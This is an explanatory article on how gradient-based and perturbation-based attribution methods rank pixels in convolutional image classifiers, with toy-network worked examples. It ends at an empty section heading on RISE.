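# How gradient and perturbation attribution methods rank pixels in convolutional image networks, and why their rankings differ

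## What is a pixel ranking?

A pixel ranking orders the pixels of an image by how much each one contributes to a neural network's output for that image. Such rankings come from attribution methods, a branch of explainable AI. An attribution method takes a trained network, an image and one of the network's outputs, and gives every pixel a score. The scores form an attribution map, also called a saliency map, sensitivity map or heatmap, and sorting the pixels by score gives the ranking. People use these maps to see which part of a photograph a network relied on, for instance whether it chose the class "greyhound" because of the animal or the grass behind it.

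*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) aimed to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of a given class. A ranking contains less information than the map of pixel scores it comes from, because it keeps only their order. Doubling every score changes the map but not the ranking, so two maps that look different may give the same ranking.

A 224 by 224 colour image, a common input size for image networks, has 50,176 pixels. A full ranking gives each pixel a place from 1 to 50,176. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so the network receives 150,528 numbers.

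### From pixel values to class scores

An image classifier is a function that takes those 150,528 numbers and returns one score for each class it can recognise. The class with the highest score is its answer. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually have 1,000 classes.

The main part of a convolutional network is the convolutional backbone, a stack of layers that turns pixel values into features. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid with high values wherever a certain pattern occurs, such as an edge or, in later layers, something like an eye. An activation layer follows, usually ReLU, which computes max(0, x), setting negative values to zero and leaving positive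 ones unchanged. Pooling layers shrink the maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the last feature maps have far fewer positions than the image has pixels. After the backbone come one or more fully connected layers. The final one is linear, so each class score is a weighted sum of features plus a constant. Simonyan and his co-authors used a network with five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256, and a final layer with 1,000 outputs.

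Attribution methods for such networks fall into two families. Gradient methods compute scores from derivatives, which measure how fast the chosen output changes when one colour value changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network, as used in training, computes the derivatives for all 150,528 values. Perturbation methods, such as occlusion and LIME, compute scores from the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, for example copies with a grey square over one part. Abhishek and Kamath point out in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) that perturbation methods work without access to the network's weights but need many runs of the network.

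### Logit or probability

Before any ranking exists, someone has to decide which output it is about. The raw score that the final linear layer gives to a class is a logit. A last step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. If z_c is the logit of class c, its probability is

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all classes, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and it is tempting to think that the choice between them cannot matter. It can.

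Pixels can rank differently by their effect on a class's logit than by their effect on its probability. Suppose three classes have logits 4, 2 and 0, so the first class has a probability of about 0.87. Brightening pixel A adds 1 to all three logits, while brightening pixel B adds 0.5 to the first logit only. A has twice the effect of B on the first logit, but it has no effect on the probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. B raises the probability to about 0.91. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that whenever a pixel changes every logit at the same rate, the derivative of the probability is zero. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that one can add the same function of the image, whatever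 it is, to every logit without changing any probability, so the derivatives of the logits can take any shape. Two networks that give identical probabilities for every image could therefore have quite different logit rankings.

The derivative of the probability with respect to an input value x makes the difference plain. Rearranged, the formula of Lerma and Lucas reads

∂p_c/∂x = p_c Σ_k p_k (∂z_c/∂x − ∂z_k/∂x).

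Each term compares the chosen class with a rival, and likelier rivals get more weight. A ranking for the probability therefore reflects what favours "greyhound" over "whippet", whereas a ranking for the logit also reflects whatever raises both scores. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the same relation holds for the maps of Grad-CAM, a gradient method that works on the last feature maps.

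Researchers have not settled whether it is better to explain the probability or the logit. Lerma and Lucas generally favour the probability but make an exception for methods like Grad-CAM, because the derivatives of a probability vanish as it approaches 1. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports nearly the opposite on its image benchmark, where Grad-CAM and its relatives did better on probabilities and methods that add up gradients along a path of images did better on logits. However, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a path method whose faithfulness score fell in all nine settings when it explained the logit instead of the probability. This score measures whether the output depends on the highly ranked pixels. These works used different tests on different methods, so they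 don't yet support a general rule.

Language models, where the ranking orders the pieces of text in a prompt, give some idea of the size of the effect. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.62 between rankings for the logit and for the probability of the same output word, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Rankings for the probability and for its logarithm agreed less, at 0.47. At any one input, the derivatives of these two differ only by a positive factor, which cannot change the order, so the disagreement must come from a method that uses more than a single gradient. Lerma and Lucas saw something similar in images. Using the logarithm made hardly any visible difference to Grad-CAM, but it did visibly change the results of a version that combines gradients from a series of images.

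### One score per pixel, with or without a sign

A gradient method computes three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel, but a ranking needs one number per pixel. Reducing the three to one is called channel pooling. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude among the three. A definition in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds the three magnitudes instead. One can also add the three values with their signs, so that positive and negative values cancel. *There and Back Again* (2020) discusses this kind of sum for the channels inside a network.

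These rules can rank pixels differently from the same derivatives. Suppose pixel P has derivatives of 0.6, −0.5 and 0, and pixel Q has derivatives of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The largest magnitude puts P first, 0.6 to 0.4. The sum of magnitudes puts Q first, 1.2 to 1.1. The signed sum also puts Q first, but by 1.2 to 0.1, and P drops far down the ranking. Perturbation methods mostly avoid this choice because they usually cover all three colour values of a pixel together.

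A related step, capping the highest scores, removes part of the ranking. Gradient maps tend to contain a few pixels with far higher values than the rest, so Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, recommend capping the scores at the 99th percentile to keep the picture from coming out almost black. This works well for display, but in a 224 by 224 image it gives the same score to the top 500 or so pixels, which erases the order among the pixels that matter most.

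The ranking also depends on whether pixels are sorted by signed score or by absolute value. A positive derivative means that raising the colour value raises the class score, and a negative one means that lowering it does. Strongly negative pixels therefore rank last by signed score but near the top by absolute value. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet. They suggest, plausibly, that the sign there reflects the lighting more than the class, since a dark ball on a bright background produces negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones. On MNIST, the sign is informative because the handwritten digits are always white on black.

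Taking absolute values mixes evidence for a class with evidence against it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues left the plain saliency map out of their comparison for this reason in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). But they also found that every gradient method they tried on Inception V3, a large ImageNet network, was poor at predicting the sign, so the sign may be of little use for networks of that kind. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) computes rank correlations both with and without signs. This is the careful approach, because a figure for agreement between two maps means little unless the reader knows whether signs were included.

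### Sensitivity and contribution

A pixel's importance can mean either its sensitivity or its contribution. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly, which the plain derivative measures. Contribution is how much of the output is due to the pixel, compared with an image in which it is absent. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution, and use an example about money to show that the two can produce opposite rankings.

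A model predicts the capital that two investments will yield after ten years as 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The model is more sensitive to the second investment, because an extra dollar there returns almost ten times as much. If the first investment is 100,000 dollars and the second is 1,000, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final 115,000 and the second contributes 10,000. The second investment therefore ranks first by sensitivity but last by contribution. Both rankings are correct, but someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the sensitivity ranking, while someone explaining where the capital came from needs the contribution ranking.

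Sensitivity and contribution also differ in images. For a linear model, a pixel's contribution relative to zero is its weight times its value, so a nearly black pixel with a large weight can have high sensitivity and low contribution. The reverse can happen in a deep network, which may already have all the evidence it can use from a feature, so that changing the feature slightly does nothing although removing it would lower the class score a lot. This is called saturation and is a standard objection to reading plain derivatives as importance. The sign also has a different meaning in the two kinds of map. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024) defines contribution so that a negative score means that removing the pixel would raise the probability of the class, whereas a negative sensitivity means that darkening the pixel slightly would raise it.

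Measuring a pixel's contribution requires a definition of what it means for the pixel to be absent. Images have no natural definition, because every pixel must have some value. The values chosen to represent absence are called the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices as all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training images, or a blurred copy of the image. None of these is neutral. If zero encodes black and the baseline is all zeros, a black pixel is identical to an absent one, so its contribution is zero. The map for a black ball on a white background will therefore assign no contribution to the ball, even when the network recognises it correctly.

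*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows how arbitrary this can be by comparing two MNIST networks that compute the same outputs. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes the same pictures with values from −1 to 0, so zero is black for the first network and white for the second. Several methods with a zero baseline gave different maps for the two networks. Plain gradients, which have no baseline, gave identical maps. So did Integrated Gradients, a method that averages derivatives between a baseline and the image, when the baseline was a black image in both encodings.

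### Why one number per pixel is not enough

In the investment model, the effect of each sum of money does not depend on the other. But ReLU and max pooling make an image network non-linear, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the other pixels, and often on the pixel's own value too. For example, an ear-shaped patch may add a lot to the score for "greyhound" when there is a muzzle next to it and almost nothing when there is none.

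The smallest example is a function that multiplies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1. Setting either input to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so each seems to account for the whole output, even though there is only 1 to divide between them. Integrated Gradients gives each input one half with a baseline of (0, 0), as Sarpong and Commey work out. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second input 1. A single number per input can't show that the inputs only work together, so each method needs its own rule for dividing the output between them. Two attribution methods can therefore rank the pixels differently even when they explain the same output against the same baseline.

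## How do gradient methods rank pixels?

Gradient methods compute derivatives by backpropagation and differ in how they use them. During training, backpropagation computes how the network's error changes with each weight. For attribution, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels.

### From the class score back to the pixels

A very small network can illustrate the whole calculation. Its input is a row of four grey pixels with values (1, 2, 0, 1). Its one convolutional filter, with weights (1, −1), subtracts from each pixel the value of the pixel on its right. The results pass through a ReLU and then a max pooling layer that covers all positions, and the pooled value is multiplied by a final weight of 3.

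The filter produces 1 − 2 = −1, 2 − 0 = 2 and 0 − 1 = −1. ReLU turns (−1, 2, −1) into (0, 2, 0), max pooling keeps the 2, and the final weight gives a class score of 6. The network responds when a pixel is brighter than the one on its right, and the largest drop in brightness is from pixel 2 to pixel 3.

The backward pass takes the layers in reverse order and multiplies by the derivative of each one.

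- **Final weight.** A small increase in the pooled value raises the score three times as much, so the derivative here is 3.
- **Max pooling.** Only the largest value reached the output, and small changes to the others would make no difference. The winner therefore receives the whole derivative, which gives (0, 3, 0).
- **ReLU.** The derivative passes wherever the input to the ReLU was positive and becomes zero everywhere else. The middle position had an input of 2, so (0, 3, 0) stays as it is.
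- **Convolution.** Each pixel collects derivatives from all the filter positions that covered it, multiplied by the weight it had there. Pixel 2 had weight 1 in the middle position and gets 3. Pixel 3 had weight −1 there and gets −3. Pixels 1 and 4 belong only to positions with a derivative of zero.

The gradient is (0, 3, −3, 0). As a check, raising pixel 2 from 2 to 2.1 raises the score to 6.3, and raising pixel 3 from 0 to 0.1 lowers it to 5.7. Simonyan and colleagues describe the last step as a convolution with the flipped filter; its usual name in software libraries is transposed convolution.

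A real backbone repeats these steps over many layers and filters, and its pooling layers and strides affect the resulting map. A 2 by 2 max pooling layer passes the whole derivative back to one of the four positions and nothing to the other three, whereas average pooling would pass a quarter to each. The stride, which is the number of positions a filter moves at a time, can also distribute the derivative unevenly. With a stride of 2, a filter three pixels wide covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once, so pixels alternately receive two contributions and one in the backward pass. In two dimensions, each pixel receives one, two or four contributions, which adds a regular grid to the map that is unrelated to the image.

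Some methods change how derivatives pass backward through ReLUs. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four units whose ReLU inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10, and whose derivatives from the layer above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Ordinary backpropagation passes only the 0.4, because only that unit was active. DeconvNet, an older visualisation method, passes every positive derivative whether or not the unit was active, so it passes both 0.4 and 1.1. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) explains that Guided Backpropagation applies both conditions, so here it would pass only the 0.4. The values that DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation give to pixels are generally not derivatives of the class score.

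### Vanilla gradient and gradient times input

The simplest method uses the derivatives directly. It often goes by the name of vanilla gradient, and its score for input value x_i is

∂z(x)/∂x_i,

where z is the chosen output, usually a logit. It needs one forward pass, one backward pass and no settings apart from the choices of output, channel pooling and sign. Simonyan and colleagues justify it with a linear approximation. For a linear classifier, the size of a weight says how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image it behaves roughly like z(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, and the weights w of this approximation are the derivatives. The approximation holds only for small changes, so this is a ranking by sensitivity.

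In the toy network, pixels 2 and 3 tie for first when ranked by absolute value, but ranking by signed score puts pixel 2 first and pixel 3 last, below two pixels that have no influence.

Simonyan and colleagues produced the first published maps by computing a map for each of ten cropped and mirrored versions of a photograph, then averaging the ten maps.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

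x_i × ∂z(x)/∂x_i.

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values takes almost no extra computation. For the toy network it gives (0, 6, 0, 0), so pixel 2 receives the entire score. Pixel 3's score drops to zero because its value is zero, even though the filter responded because that pixel was dark. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from every photograph, so in their network this would happen to pixels of average colour rather than black ones.

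The product of the gradient and the image usually looks sharper than the gradient alone, but some of that sharpness may come from the image itself. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. A clear outline of the object in the product is therefore weak evidence that the network used the outline.

### Integrated gradients

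Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. Their method averages the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the image x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂z(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

Integrated gradients changes a baseline into the image in m small steps and runs a backward pass at each step. For every input value, it averages the m derivatives and multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline.

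The scores add up to z(x) − z(x′), the change in output from the baseline to the image. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. For each small step along the line, the change in output is the sum of each input value's derivative times its change, and the method adds up these products along the whole line. Vanilla gradients lack this property. In the toy network, the gradient values sum to 0, while the output score is 6.

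Completeness also provides a test of whether m is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the right value, and they recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which was more non-linear. The check can also catch programming errors. The sample code in Alber adds up 32 gradients without dividing by 32, so its scores add up to roughly 32 times the change in output. This error doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every score by the same factor.

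The usual baseline is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores can be read as parts of the output. They also want the baseline to contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the map for an elephant would contain traces of the microscope. An image of pure noise would qualify, though they expect a black image to show edges more cleanly.

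With a black baseline, the toy network's pixel scores are (0, 6, 0, 0), the same as gradient times input. All the filter responses grow in proportion between black and the image, so max pooling always selects the same response and the gradient stays at (0, 3, −3, 0). A uniform grey baseline of (1, 1, 1, 1) also has a network score of 0, and the gradient along the line is again (0, 3, −3, 0). But pixel 2 now rises by 1 and pixel 3 falls by 1, so the pixel scores are (0, 3, 3, 0). Pixel 3 is tied for last with the black baseline and tied for first with the grey one. Both sets of pixel scores add up to 6, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

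The straight path is also a choice. Suppose a path from black brightens pixel 1 first, then pixel 4, and finally pixel 2. Pixel 1 alone produces a filter response of 1 and a class score of 3. Pixel 4 adds nothing, and pixel 2 raises the score from 3 to 6. The attributions are (3, 3, 0, 0). They are just as complete, but a pixel with no influence on the finished image ties for the highest attribution. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that methods using other paths keep all the axioms of integrated gradients except possibly symmetry, which requires that two inputs with identical roles and values get identical scores.

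Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight line with a theorem that it is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. Their uniqueness claims have not held up as first stated. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites two works with counterexamples and offers new sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely. Even with a valid uniqueness proof, someone must still choose the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues also compare integrated gradients with a method that averages over all orders of switching on the inputs. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole attribution to x₁, while the averaging method assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

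### Why raw gradients look noisy

Vanilla gradient maps of deep networks look speckled. The object is often recognisable, but strong and weak pixels alternate on it, and scattered pixels in the background also score highly. Smilkov and colleagues raise the possibility that the network really depends on those scattered pixels, but most research has looked for other causes of the speckle.

One cause is that the derivatives change abruptly from one image to the next. A network of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant while the same units are active and max pooling selects the same positions, and it jumps when one of them changes. In the toy network, raising pixel 1 from 1 to just under 4 leaves the gradient at (0, 3, −3, 0). Just above 4, the output at the first filter position exceeds the output at the middle one, and the gradient becomes (3,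 −3, 0, 0), which changes the derivative for pixel 2 from 3 to −3 even though the score hardly changes.

Deep networks have very many such boundaries. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how this affects gradients at different inputs. They began with networks that take a single number as input, with 200 units per layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring points had similar values. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so the value at one point could not be used to predict the value at the next.

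Their explanation counts paths. The derivative of an output with respect to an input is a sum over all the routes through the network that connect them. Each route contributes the product of its weights, but only if every ReLU on it is active. The gradients at two inputs are correlated to the extent that they share active routes. Suppose that each input activates half of the units in a layer and that both together activate a quarter. A unit that is active for one input is then active for the other half of the time, so each layer halves the share of common routes. After L layers the correlation is

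1/2^L,

which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

Skip connections slow this decline. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, letting part of the signal bypass the block. Residual networks (resnets) consist largely of such blocks. The bypass is the same for both inputs, which raises the correlation to (3/4)^L, or about 0.06 after ten layers, but the decline is still exponential. The correlation falls much more slowly when a resnet also has batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread. It is then proportional to 1/(β√L), where β is a factor that scales each block's output before the addition. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1, whereas in a plain network of that depth it would be indistinguishable from zero.

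The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In plain networks, the gradients for different photographs quickly lost their common structure as depth increased, but in the resnet that structure was still visible at 50 layers.

These results may not fully apply to attribution maps. The theorems cover networks with random weights before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The halving rule also assumes that two inputs activate units almost independently, so it underestimates the correlation for two nearly identical photographs. Finally, the correlation is between the gradients of different inputs, whereas speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels in a single map.

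Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph in small steps into a copy with noise too faint to see. At each step, they measured the derivatives for the three colours of one pixel in Inception V3, a trained network. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image, although the network classified every image correctly. So abrupt changes can remain after training, though this example covers only one pixel of one image.

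In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) studied the speckle itself. They used a Fourier transform to separate the coarse and fine patterns in gradient maps, then followed the fine patterns through the layers of ResNet50 and VGG16, two common ImageNet networks. The fine patterns increased at each max pooling layer, where a checkerboard appeared in the gradient. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced them considerably. In VGG16, reducing the pooling stride from 2 to 1 also reduced them, but increasing it from 2 to 4 changed little. Untrained networks behaved much like trained ones, so these patterns come from the architecture rather than from anything the network has learned about the image. ResNet50's skip connections evidently do not prevent the checkerboard.

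Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the fine patterns carry information. They predicted how the output changes when the image changes slightly, using either the full gradient or the gradient without its fine patterns. The predictions were almost equally good, while predictions from shuffled or random gradients were clearly worse. Much of the speckle is therefore probably an artefact, and the exact order of neighbouring pixels in a vanilla gradient ranking probably means little. A few scattered pixels could still matter, because an average error over the whole output could easily hide their effect.

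### SmoothGrad, VarGrad and GradientSHAP

If derivatives fluctuate from one nearly identical image to the next, an average over many such images should be more informative than any single one. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

(1/n) Σ_k ∂z(x + ε_k)/∂x_i,

where each ε_k is an array of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel value, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. The best noise level varied from image to image. The same averaging also works on top of other methods, for example integrated gradients.

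Derivatives that change sign between copies tend to cancel in the average. A pixel whose derivative is 5 in half of the copies and −5 in the other half ends up near 0, below a pixel with a constant derivative of 1. The vanilla ranking by absolute value would have put it far ahead. The cancellation requires averaging before taking the absolute value, as in the formula, since otherwise the pixel keeps its 5. But in the toy network SmoothGrad changes almost nothing, because even at 20% noise fewer than one copy in a hundred has a different winner.

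Smilkov and colleagues judged maps for a random sample of 200 images by eye and found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than vanilla or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They present fluctuating derivatives as a conjectured explanation and allow that the noise might work in another way, such as by affecting different textures differently. The findings on pooling and strides also suggest that averaging should not remove a grid caused by the stride, because the grid lies on the same pixels in every noisy copy.

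SmoothGrad's noise can push pixel values outside the permitted range, and the network was not trained on such values. For a pixel that is already black or white, half of the noisy values fall outside the range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples, and reports that they made up as much as 12.6% of samples in a simple experiment. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with the variants NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which perturbs both.

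VarGrad uses the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the derivatives instead of their average. Its scores are never negative, and they are high where the derivative varies a lot across the copies, whatever its average. A pixel with a constant derivative of 1 gets a VarGrad score of zero, while a pixel whose derivative alternates between 5 and −5 gets a high one. SmoothGrad and VarGrad can therefore rank the same two pixels in opposite orders from the same gradients.

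GradientSHAP replaces the single baseline of integrated gradients with many. It repeatedly draws a baseline, often from the training images, and a random point on the line between that baseline and the image. It then multiplies the gradient at this point by the difference between image and baseline, and averages the products. A collection of baselines is easier to defend than a single arbitrary one, but it still has to be chosen, and Sarpong and Commey list GradientSHAP among the methods that depend on the choice of reference. If the toy network's baseline is black half of the time and grey half of the time, the expected scores are (0, 4.5, 1.5, 0), which are midway between the two sets of integrated gradients and still add up to 6.

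### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It uses the feature maps A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer. The procedure in *Saliency Maps* begins with a forward pass and a backward pass from the class logit to these maps. It then averages the derivatives over each map to give the map one weight:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_uv ∂z/∂A^k_uv,

where Z is the number of positions in the map. The weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero, is the result:

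L = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A^k).

Finally, interpolation enlarges L to the size of the image. The user only has to choose a layer, not a noise level, baseline or step count.

In the toy network, the only feature map is (0, 2, 0) and its derivatives are (0, 3, 0), which average to a weight of 1. L is therefore (0, 2, 0). Stretching these three values over four pixels gives pixels 2 and 3 the same score and the outer pixels zero, so Grad-CAM locates the right pair of pixels but can't separate the bright one from the dark one.

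The ranking is coarse because the last feature maps of ResNet50 have only 7 by 7 positions for a 224 by 224 image, so the order of all 50,176 pixels is interpolated from 49 numbers. Two neighbouring pixels differ only because one is closer to the centre of a high-scoring cell. Setting negative values to zero also leaves large areas tied at the bottom, so areas that count against the class rank the same as areas that are irrelevant to it.

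Grad-CAM has traits of both gradient and perturbation methods. It takes derivatives with respect to features instead of pixels and multiplies their averages by the features, but its smooth, blocky maps look more like those of perturbation methods. Muzellec and colleagues call it a "gray-box" method for this reason, and in their Fourier analysis it lay between the two families. Since it doesn't backpropagate through the earlier layers, it also avoids the grid patterns that their pooling and strides would add. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

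Grad-CAM can highlight very different regions from methods that trace gradients back to the input pixels. *Saliency Maps* gives an example in which VGG16 classified a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. For this prediction, vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. This single example doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

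### Computing time

Running time depends mostly on the number of backward passes. Muzellec and colleagues timed the methods on ResNet50 with 100 ImageNet images and one Nvidia T4 graphics card. The pass counts below are typical settings from the literature and may differ from those used in the timings.

| Method | Backward passes per image | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1 | 0.78 |
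| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 | 46.6 |
| VarGrad | as SmoothGrad | 41.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 1, partial | 5.24 |

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad took 55 to 60 times as long as the vanilla gradient. Grad-CAM took surprisingly long for a method that needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass, as Abhishek and Kamath note. The cause is more likely the software than the amount of computation. Even the slowest of these methods took less than half a second per image, while occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, averaged 3.68 seconds per image on the same 100 images.

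## How do perturbation methods rank pixels?

Perturbation methods run the network once for each altered copy of the image, and a 224 by 224 image has far too many combinations of pixels to test them all. The methods therefore remove pixels in groups, and the ranking depends on how they form the groups, what replaces the removed pixels and how they turn the network's outputs into scores.

### Occlusion

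Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to test whether their network recognised the object or relied on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not the ball, the network predicted "tennis ball". A strong response inside the network doesn't prove that the decision depends on that response. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map of the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel.

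A common form of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the network on the original image and note the output p.
2. Cover a patch with the fill colour, run the network again and note the new output p′.
3. Add the drop p − p′ to the score of every pixel under the patch.
4. Move the patch by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeat until the patch has covered the whole image.

*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) adds up the drops in this way, after dividing each one by p. The division doesn't affect the ranking, because p is the same for every patch, but the adding can put pixels near the border at a disadvantage, because they lie under fewer patches. With 64 by 64 patches and a stride of 8, a pixel in the middle of a 224 by 224 image lies under 64 patches and a corner pixel under only one. Dividing each pixel's total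 by its number of patches removes this disadvantage. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) avoids it by padding the image and storing each drop only at the patch's own location. Some drops are negative because covering the patch raised the class score. Such patches may contain evidence for a competing class.

The patch size sets the map's level of detail. The same appendix compares six patches between 10 and 90 pixels wide on a map for "tiger cat", and calls 35 pixels a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance. That judgement is about how the map looks, and a different width might reflect the network's behaviour better. The stride mostly determines how many times the network must run. A 64 by 64 square with a stride of 8 has 21 positions in each direction, which takes 441 runs. A stride of 4 takes 1,681, and one patch for every pixel would take 50,176.

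No fill colour is neutral. Besides grey, *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a later variant that fills the patch with random pixel values. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) discuss the same problem for tests that remove or add pixels step by step. Plain colours can create false evidence, as when a network classifies an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Blurring a small region avoids hard edges but removes little information, because a good classifier can often infer the missing details from the surrounding pixels. Another option is to fill the patch with many plausible contents and average the outputs. Abhishek and Kamath describe a method of this kind as more rigorous than a grey square but extremely slow, averaging 70 minutes per explanation for VGG-16 on a graphics card.

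### Occluding the toy network

The toy network shows how these settings change a ranking. Its input is (1, 2, 0, 1), and its filter subtracts each pixel's right neighbor from that pixel. The score is 3 times the largest positive result, so this input scores 6. The gradient is (0, 3, −3, 0).

Suppose occlusion sets one pixel at a time to zero. Zeroing pixel 1 or pixel 4 doesn't change the score, and pixel 3 is already zero. Zeroing pixel 2 gives the image (1, 0, 0, 1), for which the filter produces 1, 0 and −1. Max pooling now selects the 1 at the first position, so the score is 3. The occlusion scores are (0, 3, 0, 0).

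The derivative for pixel 2 is also 3, but that agreement is a coincidence. The derivative is a rate per unit of brightness, and pixel 2 lost two units, so it would predict a drop of 6. This prediction holds only while the middle position has the largest value in the pooling. As pixel 2 darkens from 2 to 0.5, the score falls from 6 to 1.5, as the derivative predicts. At 0.5 the first position ties with the middle one, because the edge between pixels 1 and 2 is now equally strong. Darkening pixel 2 further, to 0, strengthens that edge and raises the score back to 3. The derivative therefore changes from 3 to −3 as pixel 2 passes 0.5.

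A derivative measures the effect of a very small change to a pixel, while occlusion measures only the net effect of replacing it. The two give the same result when the network is linear over the whole change, as it is here for any darkening of pixel 2 by up to 1.5. A larger change can disable one part of the network and cause other parts to compensate. Occlusion includes the effect of this compensation, but a derivative at the original image cannot. However, occlusion doesn't show how the score varies at intermediate pixel values. Setting pixel 2 to a dark grey of 0.5 would have lowered the score more than setting it to black.

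Other fill values and patch sizes give other rankings. In this table, 0 stands for black, 1 for grey and 2 for white.

| Patch and fill | Scores of pixels 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| One pixel, black | 0, 3, 0, 0 |
| One pixel, grey | 0, 3, 3, 0 |
| One pixel, white | 0, 0, 3, 0 |
| Two pixels, black, drops added | 6, 9, 3, 0 |
| Two pixels, black, drops averaged | 6, 4.5, 1.5, 0 |

With a white fill, pixel 3 ranks first, and pixel 2 ties with the irrelevant pixels because it is already white. A two-pixel patch over pixels 1 and 2 removes both the strongest edge and the edge that would have replaced it, so the score drops to zero. If we average the drops for each pixel, pixel 1 then ranks first, even though covering it alone doesn't change the score and its derivative is zero.

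Single-pixel occlusion also lacks completeness. With a black fill, the pixel scores add up to 3, but the network's output is 6 for the whole image and 0 for a black image. The missing 3 is the joint contribution of pixels 1 and 2, which removing one pixel at a time never reveals.

### RISE

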